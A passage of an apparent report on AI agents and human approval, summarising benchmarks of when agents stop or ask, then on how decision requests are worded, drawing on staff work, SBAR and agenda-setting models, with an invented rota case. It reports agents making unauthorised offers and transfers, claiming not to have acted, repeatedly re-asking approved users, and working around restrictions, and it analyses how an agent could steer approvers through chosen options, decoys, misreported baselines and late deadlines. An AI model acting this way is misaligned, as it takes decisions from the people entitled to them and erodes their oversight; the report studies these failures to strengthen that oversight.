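| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Each cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the checkpoint blocked the action, then the share of safe scenarios that the agent completed without needless friction. Under the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. It and the Claude models kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. With the checkpoint, all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous actions.

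The checkpoint probably contributed less to the recovery in usefulness than the table suggests. Its prompt also told the agent not to ask again once the user had approved, which the cautious prompt did not. That instruction alone might have prevented much of the repeated asking. There are also so few safe scenarios that each one moves the score by about four percentage points, and the 144 scenarios are variations on 24 that people wrote. The increase in blocked actions is better supported, because it appeared in every model and rests on 120 cases.

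### Whether agents stop in time

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers more reasons for stopping. It contains 263 software-generated pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask a question in the other. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them well designed.

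The reasons for stopping fall into eight groups. An agent can find five of them before it starts:

- a missing detail, such as which patient's record to send
- an ambiguous instruction, such as "clean up my Gmail"
- contradictory demands, such as a flight to Paris that departs from Paris
- a high-stakes action with no sign that the user has considered the consequences
- a lack of any tool that could do the job

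The other three emerge during the work: an essential tool fails, sources conflict, or the agent discovers a new risk.

Half the tasks ask the agent to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The agent passes the version in which it should stop only if it avoids every critical action and says that it is refusing or asking. The other half ask only for a report, so a language model grades only the reply. The main score counts a pair only if the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

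Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all older than the leading models of December 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) were statistically tied, and the average score was 45.7%. Models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but 59.1% of those on which they should have stopped. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when sources conflicted, averaging 28%. They were no more likely to stop when an action would change something than when the task was only to write a report.

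Agents stopped properly in about 60% of the runs where they should have stopped. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but never reported the problem, which leaves the user waiting for work that isn't coming. In 20%, they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they either acted and then told the user they hadn't, or noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

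Liu and colleagues examined 1,637 runs in which the reason to stop emerged during the work. In 74% of the failures to stop, the agent continued after receiving a tool result that contained the reason. In 23% the agent never uncovered it, and in 3% it acted too early to have seen it. Better searching would therefore fix only a minority of the failures. Preventing the rest would require an agent that treats what it has read as a reason to stop, or a gate that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets what it reads.

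### The price of stopping too often

An agent can raise its rate of correct stops just by stopping more. Liu and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate that habit from real discrimination. Let *H* be the share of cases in which the agent stops when it should, and *F* the share in which it stops when it should act. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

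*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*k* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the agent is better at telling the two kinds of task apart, and a higher *k* means it is more inclined to act. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *d′* of 1.73 and a *k* of 0.01. Solving the two equations gives an *H* of about 80% and an *F* of about 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a *d′* of 2.06 and a *k* of 0.56, which give an *H* of about 68% and an *F* of about 6%. The two models tied on the main score, but Opus caught more of the bad tasks and interrupted about three times as many good ones.

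Which agent a company should prefer depends on how often tasks go wrong. The benchmark has equal numbers of good and bad tasks, but in an office perhaps 2% would be bad. Out of 1,000 office tasks, Opus would stop on about 2.5 more of the 20 bad ones than Gemini would, and on about 130 more of the 980 good ones. That is more than 50 needless stops for each extra error caught. At $25 a stop, catching each of those errors costs roughly $1,350, which is worth paying for a $10,000 invoice but not for a box of pens. This assumes that someone corrects the error once the agent stops, and that the agents would behave in an office as they did in the test.

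The software around a model also affects this balance. When Liu and colleagues ran Opus in a different harness, it passed 92% of the tasks on which it should have stopped, up from 79%, but its score on the tasks it should have carried out fell from 76% to 70%. A company that changes its agent software should therefore retest how often the agent asks.

### Agents among coworkers

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, a task ends when the agent refuses or asks, so the test can't show whether the agent asked the right person or waited for the answer. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests both by giving an agent a job for one simulated working day. The benchmark has 100 such days across 60 occupations, with 482 coworkers played by language models. Each coworker has a role, some authority and their own goals. Work arrives by email, chat and calendar, and the clock advances 30 simulated seconds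 each turn the agent takes.

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station and must rebuild the schedule when a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must also tell everyone affected, including an advertiser who had booked time in the show. The advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, implies that the sales manager must agree in writing before anyone offers a replacement slot. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best model in the test, attempted the task three times and passed every check in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer.

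A language model grades each day against a list of things the agent must or must not do, 566 in all, and the agent has to pass every item for the day to count. Barres and colleagues ran eleven models three times on each task, most at both low and high reasoning effort. At its highest effort, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of runs. It solved 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% all three times. The 50% figure matters more to an employer, because an agent that makes an unauthorised offer at work can't redo the day.

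The average model passed 92.8% of the checks it could meet on its own with what it had been given, and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. It passed 74.9% of the checks on respecting authority and other people's responsibilities, and the three best configurations reached 86%. It passed 81.7% of the checks on keeping people informed, which include escalating to the person who decides.

Some of these failures came from acting without proper approval, and others from waiting too long. A language model that read the failed runs counted 309 failed checks in which an agent put its own judgement above that of the person entitled to decide, 271 in which it gave in to pressure from someone without authority, and 243 in which it promised something that a colleague had yet to approve. In 154 cases the agent asked the right person but acted within minutes, before they could reply. One of the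 most common failures, with 573 cases, was waiting past a known deadline, often for someone else. Telling an agent to "ask and wait" is therefore not enough. The request also needs a deadline and a statement of what the agent will do if nobody replies by then.

More reasoning mainly helped models do what was required, and it reduced overstepping less. Among the nine models that ran at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher level cut failures to do something required by 30% but overstepping by only 10%. More capable models also overstepped less. Overstepping fell by a factor of 2.4 from the three weakest configurations to the three strongest, while failures to do something required fell by a factor of 5.4.

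That qualifies Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the ability to stop is largely independent of the ability to do tasks. In their own results, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at telling when to stop, although newer DeepSeek models mostly became more willing to act. Restraint seems to improve as models do, but more slowly than their other abilities and not in every model family.

People also found these tasks hard. Professionals, most of them using an AI assistant, took the agent's place on 27 of the tasks. They passed 49% of the checks on authority and responsibility, compared with 68% for the average agent and 90% for Astra 6.2. The comparison favours the agents because the professionals were new to each company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than normal. Still, it shows that knowing who should make a decision takes more than common sense, even for experienced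 workers.

Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the set is harder than a random sample of office work, and the pass rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary office work. The coworkers may also be more patient than real ones, and the automated grader may be slightly lenient. Two human reviewers discussed a set of earlier runs and agreed on every check in 150 of them. The grader's verdict differed from theirs on eight of those, and each time it had passed a run that they failed.

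In October 2026, developers reported related problems in their own agents. Some had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, or had treated routine instructions as permission.

A second model doesn't reliably catch an overstep either, unless someone tells it the rules. Barres and colleagues gave five of the models 446 completed runs, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the runs that had failed. In 39% of the lapses they let through, the models described the act that broke the rule and called it correct. Every time they reviewed the two television days with the unauthorised offer, they approved them. One model noted that the sales manager had not yet answered but reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule", referring to the programming director. Neither the agent nor this reviewer was in doubt,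 so a trigger based on uncertainty would not have stopped the offer. A rule requiring the sales manager's written agreement before any replacement slot went to an advertiser would have stopped it.

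## What a decision request should contain

A *decision request* is the message in which an agent sets out a decision, the options and its recommendation, and asks for an answer. A rule requiring the sales manager's agreement would have made the television station's agent ask before it offered the advertiser a new slot. But if the agent had asked only "Is it all right to offer the advertiser another slot?", the sales manager would not have known which slot it meant or at what price, and a yes could have covered almost any offer.

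### The fields and their purposes

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) requires each message that a fleet of coding agents sends its owner to name the outcome at stake, ask a question the owner can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide. Jarmak runs such a fleet but has not measured whether the format saves time or catches more errors. The argument for including each item therefore depends mostly on the mistake it should prevent.

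The request should open with the decision, worded as a question. "The printer needs attention" doesn't tell the office manager what to answer. "Which printer should we buy?" does, but it rules out a repair. "What should I do about the broken printer?" leaves every option open.

Next, the agent should explain why it can't make the decision itself. The approver can then check that the request has reached the right person and see whether the agent needs permission or only a fact. When the same reason comes up every week, the company may want to change the agent's mandate.

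The options should include doing nothing, because a refusal has consequences too. An office manager who turns down a new printer may not realise that the repair contract on the old one runs out on Friday. The request should give each option's full cost and the last point at which someone could undo it, since two actions could cost the same and carry very different risks. Jarmak contrasts restarting a service, which another restart can often reverse, with replacing the credentials that programs use to log in, which may lock out the people who would have to fix any damage.

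The agent should then give its evidence, with sources and dates, and list what it did not check. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or possible consequences. If the agent gives a confidence figure, it should state what the figure refers to, since "90% confident" could mean that the price is right or that the printer suits the office. Jarmak argues that reviewers also need to know which past cases the figure comes from.

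A recommendation saves the approver time. It is most useful when the agent names the fact it depends on, as in "Buy the $740 printer, unless the repair shop can come before Thursday," so that the approver knows what to check. The deadline should be the time when an option stops being available, and the agent should give the reason so that the approver can tell a real limit from the agent's own schedule. The agent should also state what will happen if the approver doesn't reply, which for most actions is nothing.

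The request should end with the exact action that approval would release, such as buying one printer of a named model from a named seller for no more than $760 with delivery. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can pause before an action and pass on the name of the software function and the values it would use, so that a person can approve or reject it. These details are precise, but an office manager may not understand a function name and a stock code, so the request also needs a plain description. Ordinary software should generate that description from the same values, because one written by the agent may not match the action that runs.

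Approvers sometimes want to approve similar future actions too. AWS recommends limiting these standing approvals to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making them revocable. "Always allow orders from this seller" would let the agent make every later purchase there without asking the office manager, whatever the price.

### Staff papers, decision memoranda and SBAR

Armies, governments and hospitals developed formats for requesting decisions long before AI agents existed. One of the best known comes from the US Army. Lerch (1942), in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, told staff officers to study a problem until they had "a single proposed action" that their chief could approve or disapprove. Officers could consult one another but should not ask the chief what to do or trouble him with details. The usual result was one document, ready to sign, with no covering comment.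 Before submitting it, an officer had to consider whether he would sign it himself and stake his professional reputation on it. The text's origin is disputed. *Staff work* (2018), a blog post that reproduces it, notes that it has also been attributed to a Canadian brigadier, G.E.R. Smith, in 1943.

The doctrine suits AI agents in one respect, since they should finish their research before interrupting anyone. The rest transfers less well. An agent that doesn't know which of two employees should get a bonus ought to ask. AI agents also have no professional reputation to stake, and under the doctrine the chief doesn't see the alternatives the officer rejected.

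A US government decision memorandum typically sets out the issue, the background, several options with arguments for and against, and a recommendation. It ends with lines where the official marks a choice. But listing several options doesn't guarantee a real choice. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained in his memoir *White House Years* that departments would put their preferred option between two absurd ones.

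Hospitals use SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) for urgent calls and patient handovers. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a nurse calling a doctor. The nurse says that Mr Lakewood is having trouble breathing (situation) and that he is 54, has chronic lung disease and has suddenly got worse (background). She can't hear breath sounds on the right side of his chest and thinks he has a collapsed lung (assessment). She asks the doctor to come at once and suggests a chest tube (recommendation).

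An agent's request should separate what the agent observed from what it concluded, so that the approver can use the observation and still reject the conclusion. A nurse does this when she tells a doctor what she heard separately from what she thinks it means. Asking junior staff for a recommendation also encourages them to give a senior colleague their opinion, but agents rarely need that encouragement.

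| | Completed staff work | Decision memorandum | SBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown | One | Several | Usually one |
| Evidence | Only if the chief asks | Background and arguments | Background and current observations |
| Expected answer | Approve or disapprove | Mark an option | Act on the suggestion or question it |
| Default on silence | None | Usually none | None |

None of the three was designed for a subordinate that can act within seconds of a reply or a missed deadline. An agent's request therefore needs to state more explicitly what the agent will do if no one replies in time and what it will do if approved.

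### What studies of SBAR found

SBAR has the most research behind it of these formats, but that research is about patient care, so it applies only indirectly to approvals. Müller and colleagues found 11 studies that introduced SBAR into routine care and measured harm to patients. The studies tracked 26 outcomes, such as falls, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers. Eight improved significantly, 11 improved without any reported statistical test, six did not change significantly and one got worse. Only one study was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated nine of the 11 as weak. Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after introducing SBAR, so other improvements made in the same period could explain the results.

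A later review, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), reached no firmer conclusion, rating the evidence that SBAR improves patient safety as low in certainty. The review included a randomised trial of an extended version of SBAR in German intensive care, covering 1,038 admissions. Doctors used the checklist on a tablet at shift changes, and in the control periods the tablet showed an unrelated checklist. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care.

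In a small experiment, an SBAR form did not ensure that nurses passed on the important facts. In *Evaluation of a problem-specific SBAR tool* (2013), Joffe, Turley and colleagues had 20 nurses phone doctors about simulated cases, with and without forms written for each type of problem. Nurses nearly always described the immediate situation, such as a confused patient. They mentioned the key background fact, such as a low sodium level, in 14% of calls with the form and 31% without it. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but it gives no sign that the form helped. When a nurse left the fact out, the doctor's questions seldom brought it up.

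Software can require an agent to include evidence in its request, but the agent may still provide irrelevant facts. For decisions the company can foresee, it is safer to have software fetch the key figures directly, such as the remaining budget and the age of the price quote.

Another handover format, I-PASS, has better evidence behind it. It covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, the actions needed and what might go wrong, and it ends with the receiver summarising what they heard. McCarthy and colleagues found ten studies that gave moderate certainty that it reduces errors and harm. It was usually introduced with workshops, role-play, observation and feedback, so we can't attribute all of the benefit to the receiver's summary. That step is still easy to copy. An approver who types "one printer, up to $760" has shown what they think they are approving, and software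 can compare that with the order.

### Why whoever writes the options holds power

Even a complete and accurate request can favour one result, because the approver chooses only among the options in it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the extreme case, in which only a public body that wants to spend as much as possible can propose a budget, and voters must accept its proposal or keep the status quo.

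The same reasoning works for a single approver. Suppose the office manager would like 10 boxes of paper in the stockroom and there are 4. The company scores the agent on never running out, so the agent favours the largest order it can get approved. Assume that the office manager minds a surplus exactly as much as a shortage of the same size. The value she puts on a stock of *x* boxes is then

*v*(*x*) = −|*x* − 10|

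Keeping 4 boxes is worth −6 to her, so she will accept any proposal worth at least that much, meaning a stock from 4 to 16. If she can answer only yes or no, the agent can propose 16 and get it, even though she would have preferred any number from 5 to 15. She values 16 and 4 equally, and the model assumes that she says yes in a tie. A proposal of 15 would give her a definite reason to accept.

If *m* is the approver's ideal and *q* is a status quo below it, the most that the agent can obtain is

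*x* = 2*m* − *q*

With 7 boxes in stock the maximum falls to 13, and with none it rises to 20, so the proposer can extract more when the status quo is worse. If the office manager minded each surplus box twice as much as each missing one, she would accept at most 13 with 4 in stock.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters can be better off if the proposer may raise some tax without asking them, because a refusal then leaves them with a tolerable budget instead of none. Similarly, if the agent may restock to 7 boxes on its own, and does so whenever the office manager refuses a larger order, it can get at most 13 boxes approved instead of 16. Limited authority to act without approval can therefore give the approver more control over the agent's larger requests.

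The model also shows why the description of doing nothing needs its own evidence. If that description is accurate, the approver never ends up worse off than if she had refused. But suppose the agent reports 2 boxes when there are 4. She would then accept up to 18, which is 8 boxes from her ideal, while the true status quo is only 6 away. An honest miscount would have the same effect as a deliberate misreport.

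Real approvals are less rigid than this model, which assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want. Rosenthal, one of its creators, acknowledges in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. An office manager, unlike a voter, can usually reply "Make it 10", but not on a screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons.

### Formal and real authority

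The office manager in this example at least knows how much paper she wants, but an approver often knows much less than the agent about the options. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can overrule a subordinate at any time, but if she is poorly informed, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal because her own choice might be worse.

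In their model, the principal learns what every option is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite option, worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his favourite, which on average is worth α*B* to her. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of informing herself, her expected benefit is

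*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose the best supplier is worth $1,000 to the company, the office manager informs herself in 20% of cases, the agent is informed in 90%, and α is 0.7. The expected benefit is $200 + $504 = $704. The office manager approves every contract but chooses the supplier herself in only 20% of cases. The agent chooses in 72%, and neither chooses in the remaining 8%.

If she informed herself in half the cases, the benefit would rise to $815. The extra reading is worthwhile only if it costs less than $111. With a better-aligned agent (α = 0.95), it would be worth only $43.50. An approver who barely reads a reliable agent's requests may therefore be using her time sensibly. But if she believes α is 0.95 when it is 0.7, she will skip a check that costs $60 and would have been worth $111.

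The model assumes that an uninformed subordinate would rather admit ignorance than recommend something, because a bad choice would hurt him too. That assumption is weak for AI agents. In the test by Liu and colleagues, agents went ahead in about a fifth of the runs where they should have stopped. Approving an agent's proposals without reading them is riskier than the model implies if some are guesses.

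Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority, since the principal has less time to investigate. Their examples include outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they become involved only when it arrives. An agent gains similar authority when it sends a complicated contract for approval ten minutes before the offer expires. A company could limit this by requiring agents to report an upcoming decision as soon as they see it, before the options are ready.

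In the model, close checking gives the subordinate less reason to look for good projects, since the principal may overrule them. An AI agent has no career or personal benefit to protect, so close checking probably reduces its effort less than it would a human subordinate's.

### A "none of these" answer

The simplest way to weaken the agent's control over the options is to let the approver reject them all, but how much this helps depends on what happens after she does. In the paper example, suppose the office manager can answer "none of these" and name her own number, and that she minds doing this as much as getting an order 2 boxes off her ideal. She will then reject anything above 12, so the agent can no longer get 16. But if "none of these" only cancels the order, it is the same as "no" and the agent can still get 16. If it makes the agent write a new proposal, an approver who is short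 of time may see 16 again. The "none of these" option therefore needs a space for the approver to state what she wants instead.

Research on shoppers gives this remedy mixed support. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson found that people who could decline to choose were less likely to pick the compromise in the middle of a range, which should help against the arrangement Kissinger described. But they were more influenced by decoys, which are options clearly worse than one of the others that make that other option look better. An agent that lists an overpriced printer beside the one it favours could therefore still sway an approver who is free to refuse both.

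### Options generated by rule

A company can instead decide in advance which options every request must include. A request for stock might have to list totals of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 boxes, in which case the office manager picks 10. If the listed totals are *s* boxes apart and cover the range she might want, one of them is within *s*/2 boxes of her ideal. A request for equipment might have to include a repair, the cheapest model that meets the specification, the agent's own choice, and doing nothing.

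Romer and Rosenthal's theory supports using a fixed rule to add options that the agent leaves out. In their theory, the proposer has power because no one else can make proposals, and under open competition the result would normally match what the median voter wants. A fixed rule also helps with security. AWS warns against letting a language model alone decide how risky a request is, since hostile text in the material it reads could cause it to rate the request as safe. The same text could lead an agent to drop an option, which a fixed rule would restore.

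A rule that requires certain options can't supply one that nobody foresaw, such as borrowing the neighbouring firm's printer for a week. The agent also fills in the details of each option. If it gets only one quote for the repair and that quote is expensive, the repair is on the list but isn't a real alternative. A sensible compromise is to let the agent add options but never remove the required ones, and to have software collect the quotes where it can. The list must also stay short enough for someone to read.

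### Source data beside the summary

Showing the approver the original data makes it easier for her to inform herself, which raises *E* in Aghion and Tirole's terms. The research Jarmak reviews mostly supports this when the data allow a real check. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people engaged more with the task, and relied less blindly on AI, when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Fok and Weld surveyed research on AI explanations and concluded that explanations rarely helped people and AI together outperform either alone unless the explanations helped the person verify the answer.

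The most useful data in a decision request are those that could prove the agent wrong. Jarmak suggests that a request to change a database might include the results of testing both the change and its reversal on representative data. A request to buy a printer could show the seller's page, captured that morning, next to the price in the agent's summary. A long account of the agent's reasoning would add to the office manager's reading without providing anything to check it against.

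A complete log can hide the one line that matters, but an agent that selects extracts can leave that line out. People may not look for a missing fact, as Joffe's doctors illustrate. In a laboratory study of 28 developers by Tang and colleagues (also reviewed by Jarmak), those who knew that code was machine-generated searched and checked more and repaired it better, but their mental workload rose. The request itself should therefore include the few figures on which the decision depends, with a link to the rest.

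### A judgment before the recommendation

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards the first answer they see. Evidence from medical imaging indicates that advice presented as coming from AI has this effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

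Hiding the recommendation until the approver has made a provisional choice should reduce this pull. Jarmak describes an experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of "cognitive forcing" (steps that make people think before they accept an answer) with 199 participants. Unlike explanations, it reduced overreliance on the AI, though it didn't eliminate it. People disliked the versions that worked best, and cognitive forcing mainly helped those who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

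Answering first can also make people too reluctant to accept good advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer to finish the task, which weakens the usual objection that the extra step takes too much time.

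Hiding the agent's recommendation works only if the approver also has some independent knowledge. A radiologist can read an X-ray without help, but an office manager who first hears of a supplier in the agent's request has little to judge by except the agent's options and evidence, so hiding the recommendation removes only part of the agent's influence. The step makes most sense for high-stakes decisions on which the approver has relevant experience.

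For other decisions, Jarmak proposes a lighter check, in which the approver answers a question about the action instead of ticking a box to confirm they reviewed it. Before approving a payment, for example, the approver might have to say which delivery the invoice covers. An approver in a hurry can still guess, but the software can hold the payment if the answer is wrong.

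## A staffing decision worked through

A decision about staff affects people who may never see the agent's request. A manager who approves the wrong printer loses the company some money, but a bad change to the rota may take away someone's free weekend or a day's pay. An agent's request about staff therefore has to be fair to them as well as useful to the manager.

### A cancelled Saturday shift

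This case and its figures are invented. A shop uses an agent to manage its rota. Under its safety rules, the shop needs three people on Saturday to open for the full eight hours, from 10:00 to 18:00. At 18:00 on Friday, one of the three scheduled workers cancels.

The agent may commit up to $200 without asking, enough to pay one person for eight hours at the ordinary rate of $25 an hour. It offers the shift at that rate to the five employees who have Saturday off, and nobody accepts. Every other option costs more than $200, so it has to ask the shop manager.

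One possibility is to offer the shift as voluntary overtime for $300. Someone accepts such an offer about 70% of the time. If nobody does, the agent can book an agency worker later in the evening for $400. The average cost is

0.7 × $300 + 0.3 × $400 = $330

Booking an agency worker straight away would cost $360. Shortening the opening hours so that two people can manage would lose the shop about $500.

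Overtime is the cheapest choice on average, but permission to spend $300 won't always be enough. Three times in ten, the agent will need $400 for the agency at 20:30, when the manager may no longer be checking her phone. The agent should therefore ask her to approve both steps at once.

### The complete request

At 18:20 the agent sends the manager this message:

> How should we cover Saturday's shift, 10:00 to 18:00? Please reply by 19:30. One of the three people on the shift cancelled at 18:00. I offered it at ordinary pay to the five people who are off that day. Two said no and three haven't replied. I need your decision because the other options cost more than the $200 I can commit. Option A is to offer the shift as voluntary overtime for $300 until 20:30, then book an agency worker for $400 if nobody takes it. The average cost is $330, and I can withdraw the offer until someone accepts.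 Option B is to book an agency worker now for $360. The agency holds this price until 20:00 and gives no refund if we cancel. Option C is to open from 12:00 to 16:00 with two people, which would lose us about $500. You can still choose C on Saturday morning. I recommend A because someone accepted 14 of our last 20 overtime offers made the evening before a shift. If you think the chance of someone accepting this weekend is below 40%, B has the lower average cost. I haven't checked whether anyone is away, or whether the agency will still have someone at 20:30. If you haven't replied by 19:30, I will ask the deputy manager, who can also approve this. If neither of you has replied by 20:00, I won't spend more than $200 or change the opening hours. I will leave the ordinary-pay offer open and tell Saturday's shift leader tonight that she may be one person short. Replying "A" allows one overtime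 payment of $300 or one agency booking of up to $400, for this shift only. You can also tell me to do something else.

The message sets the manager's deadline at 19:30 because the agency's price expires at 20:00. If she doesn't answer, her deputy has half an hour in which all three options are still open. If nobody decides, the shift leader would have to shorten the hours anyway, because two people can't keep the shop open all day, so doing nothing isn't a separate option.

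The message also leaves out why the worker cancelled. The manager doesn't need details of the worker's health to arrange cover, and the message may later go to her deputy.

### Two worse requests

Suppose the agent had written, "We're short-staffed tomorrow. Are you happy for me to sort out cover?" The manager would probably say yes. She might be thinking of a few phone calls at ordinary pay, while the agent could take her answer as permission to spend $400 or to call in someone who is on holiday. A careful manager would ask what cover costs and who is free, but each question would leave staff less time to consider an offer. And if she is driving, she wouldn't know from the vague message that a price expires at 20:00.

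A precise request can also mislead. Suppose the agent lists only the agency at $360 and the shorter hours at $500, and recommends the agency. Both figures are right, and the recommendation appears to save $140. The manager approves it without knowing that overtime would have cost $30 less on average, and her staff never get the chance to earn the extra $100. The agent might leave overtime out for an innocent reason, such as assuming that people who ignored the shift at $200 wouldn't want it at $300. It might also do so because the shop scores it on how quickly it fills shifts, and an agency confirms within minutes.

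Leaving out half an option has a similar effect. If the agent describes A as "offer overtime, $300", it looks $60 cheaper than the agency when the real difference is $30. The manager's approval also wouldn't cover the evenings when everyone declines.

### When the recommendation changes

The choice between overtime and the agency depends mostly on one number. If *a* is the chance that someone accepts the overtime, option A costs on average

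300*a* + 400(1 − *a*) = 400 − 100*a*

dollars. That is less than $360 whenever *a* is above 0.4, which is where the request gets its 40%. If acceptance falls to 30%, the average rises to $370 and the manager should book the agency now.

With only 20 offers, 14 of them accepted, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, but overtime is cheaper throughout that range. A bigger worry is that the 20 offers may have come from ordinary weekends. If Saturday falls in the school holidays and three of the five people are away, the rate may be closer to 30%. The manager probably knows whether this is so and the agent may not, so the agent tells her in the request which fact would change the answer.

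She needn't worry as much about whether the agency will have anyone left at 20:30. Even if the agency never had anyone, and the shop lost $500 each time nobody took the overtime, option A would cost 0.7 × $300 + 0.3 × $500 = $360 on average, the same as booking the agency now.

The figures leave out a cost that builds up slowly. If staff notice that a $200 offer at six o'clock often becomes a $300 offer by seven, they have good reason to ignore the first one. The shop would then pay overtime for shifts that someone used to take at ordinary pay. An agent that treats each Friday as a separate problem would recommend overtime every time and never mention this cost. With only $30 between the options, the manager could reasonably choose either. She might prefer to keep the money among her own staff or to give tired people a weekend off.

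### What waiting costs

The agent spends no money while it waits for an answer, but a late answer leaves the shop with worse options. If the manager replies at 18:25, staff have two hours to consider the overtime. If her deputy replies at 20:00, they have half an hour. Suppose the shorter notice cuts the chance of acceptance to 50%. Option A then costs $350 on average instead of $330, and the agency's $360 price is no longer available.

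If nobody replies, the shop most likely opens for shorter hours and loses $500, which is $170 more than the recommended option. Suppose this happens one time in ten and the manager replies promptly the rest of the time. The average cost of a cancelled shift is then

0.9 × $330 + 0.1 × $500 = $347

On these figures, the $200 limit costs the shop $17 per cancellation, plus the manager's time. That may be worth it if she sometimes catches a mistake, such as an overtime offer to someone who has just worked six days in a row.

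She could cut most of this cost without giving up the decision. If the mandate let the agent book an agency worker for up to $360 whenever a required shift was still uncovered at 19:55 and nobody had replied, the average cost would fall to 0.9 × $330 + 0.1 × $360 = $333. But she has to give this permission in advance. An agent that books the worker because it expects she would have agreed is exceeding its mandate, even though it saves the shop $140.

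### Telling planners how uncertain a forecast is

In the request, the agent expresses its uncertainty as a count, 14 out of 20, and a threshold, 40%, rather than as a chart with a shaded band of possible acceptance rates. Research on hospital rotas suggests that many planners would misread the band.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype with 16 people at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their deputies, who plan shifts regularly, and four were nurses. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. It also suggested changes to individual shifts, which the planner could accept or decline one at a time.

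Every participant used three versions of the forecast. The plainest showed a single line. Another added a shaded band around the line, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain, and a short note on how to read it. The last added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

With all three versions, participants were good at finding the days on which the rota needed changing. They averaged at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means naming every correct day and no wrong ones. They did far worse when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, averaging between 0.28 and 0.50. Many picked the day on which the band reached its highest or lowest point instead of judging uncertainty by the band's width, and the note didn't correct this mistake.

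The band also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 out of 7 with the plain line to 3.9. This looks more like confusion than a sound response to real uncertainty, because the same people were misreading the band and their confidence had no significant link to how well they did. Confidence rose to 4.4 when the past forecasts were added, but that was not significantly different from either of the other versions. Participants always saw that version last, so practice could also explain the rise.

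A study of sixteen people at one hospital can't show how planners in general read charts, and earlier studies in other fields had found that people understood such bands without help. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks. Still, one participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?", and that question applies to most requests that give a confidence figure. Another participant's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. The 40% threshold likewise connects the uncertainty to a choice for the shop manager. Giving the evidence as a count may also help. In a skin cancer screening task by Cao and colleagues, which Rollwagen and colleagues review, people relied on an AI more appropriately when it gave its uncertainty as a frequency.

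In the second half of the experiment, participants judged six suggested shift changes with a short explanation under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Most of those who engaged with the explanations liked them, and several said they felt more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without explanations.

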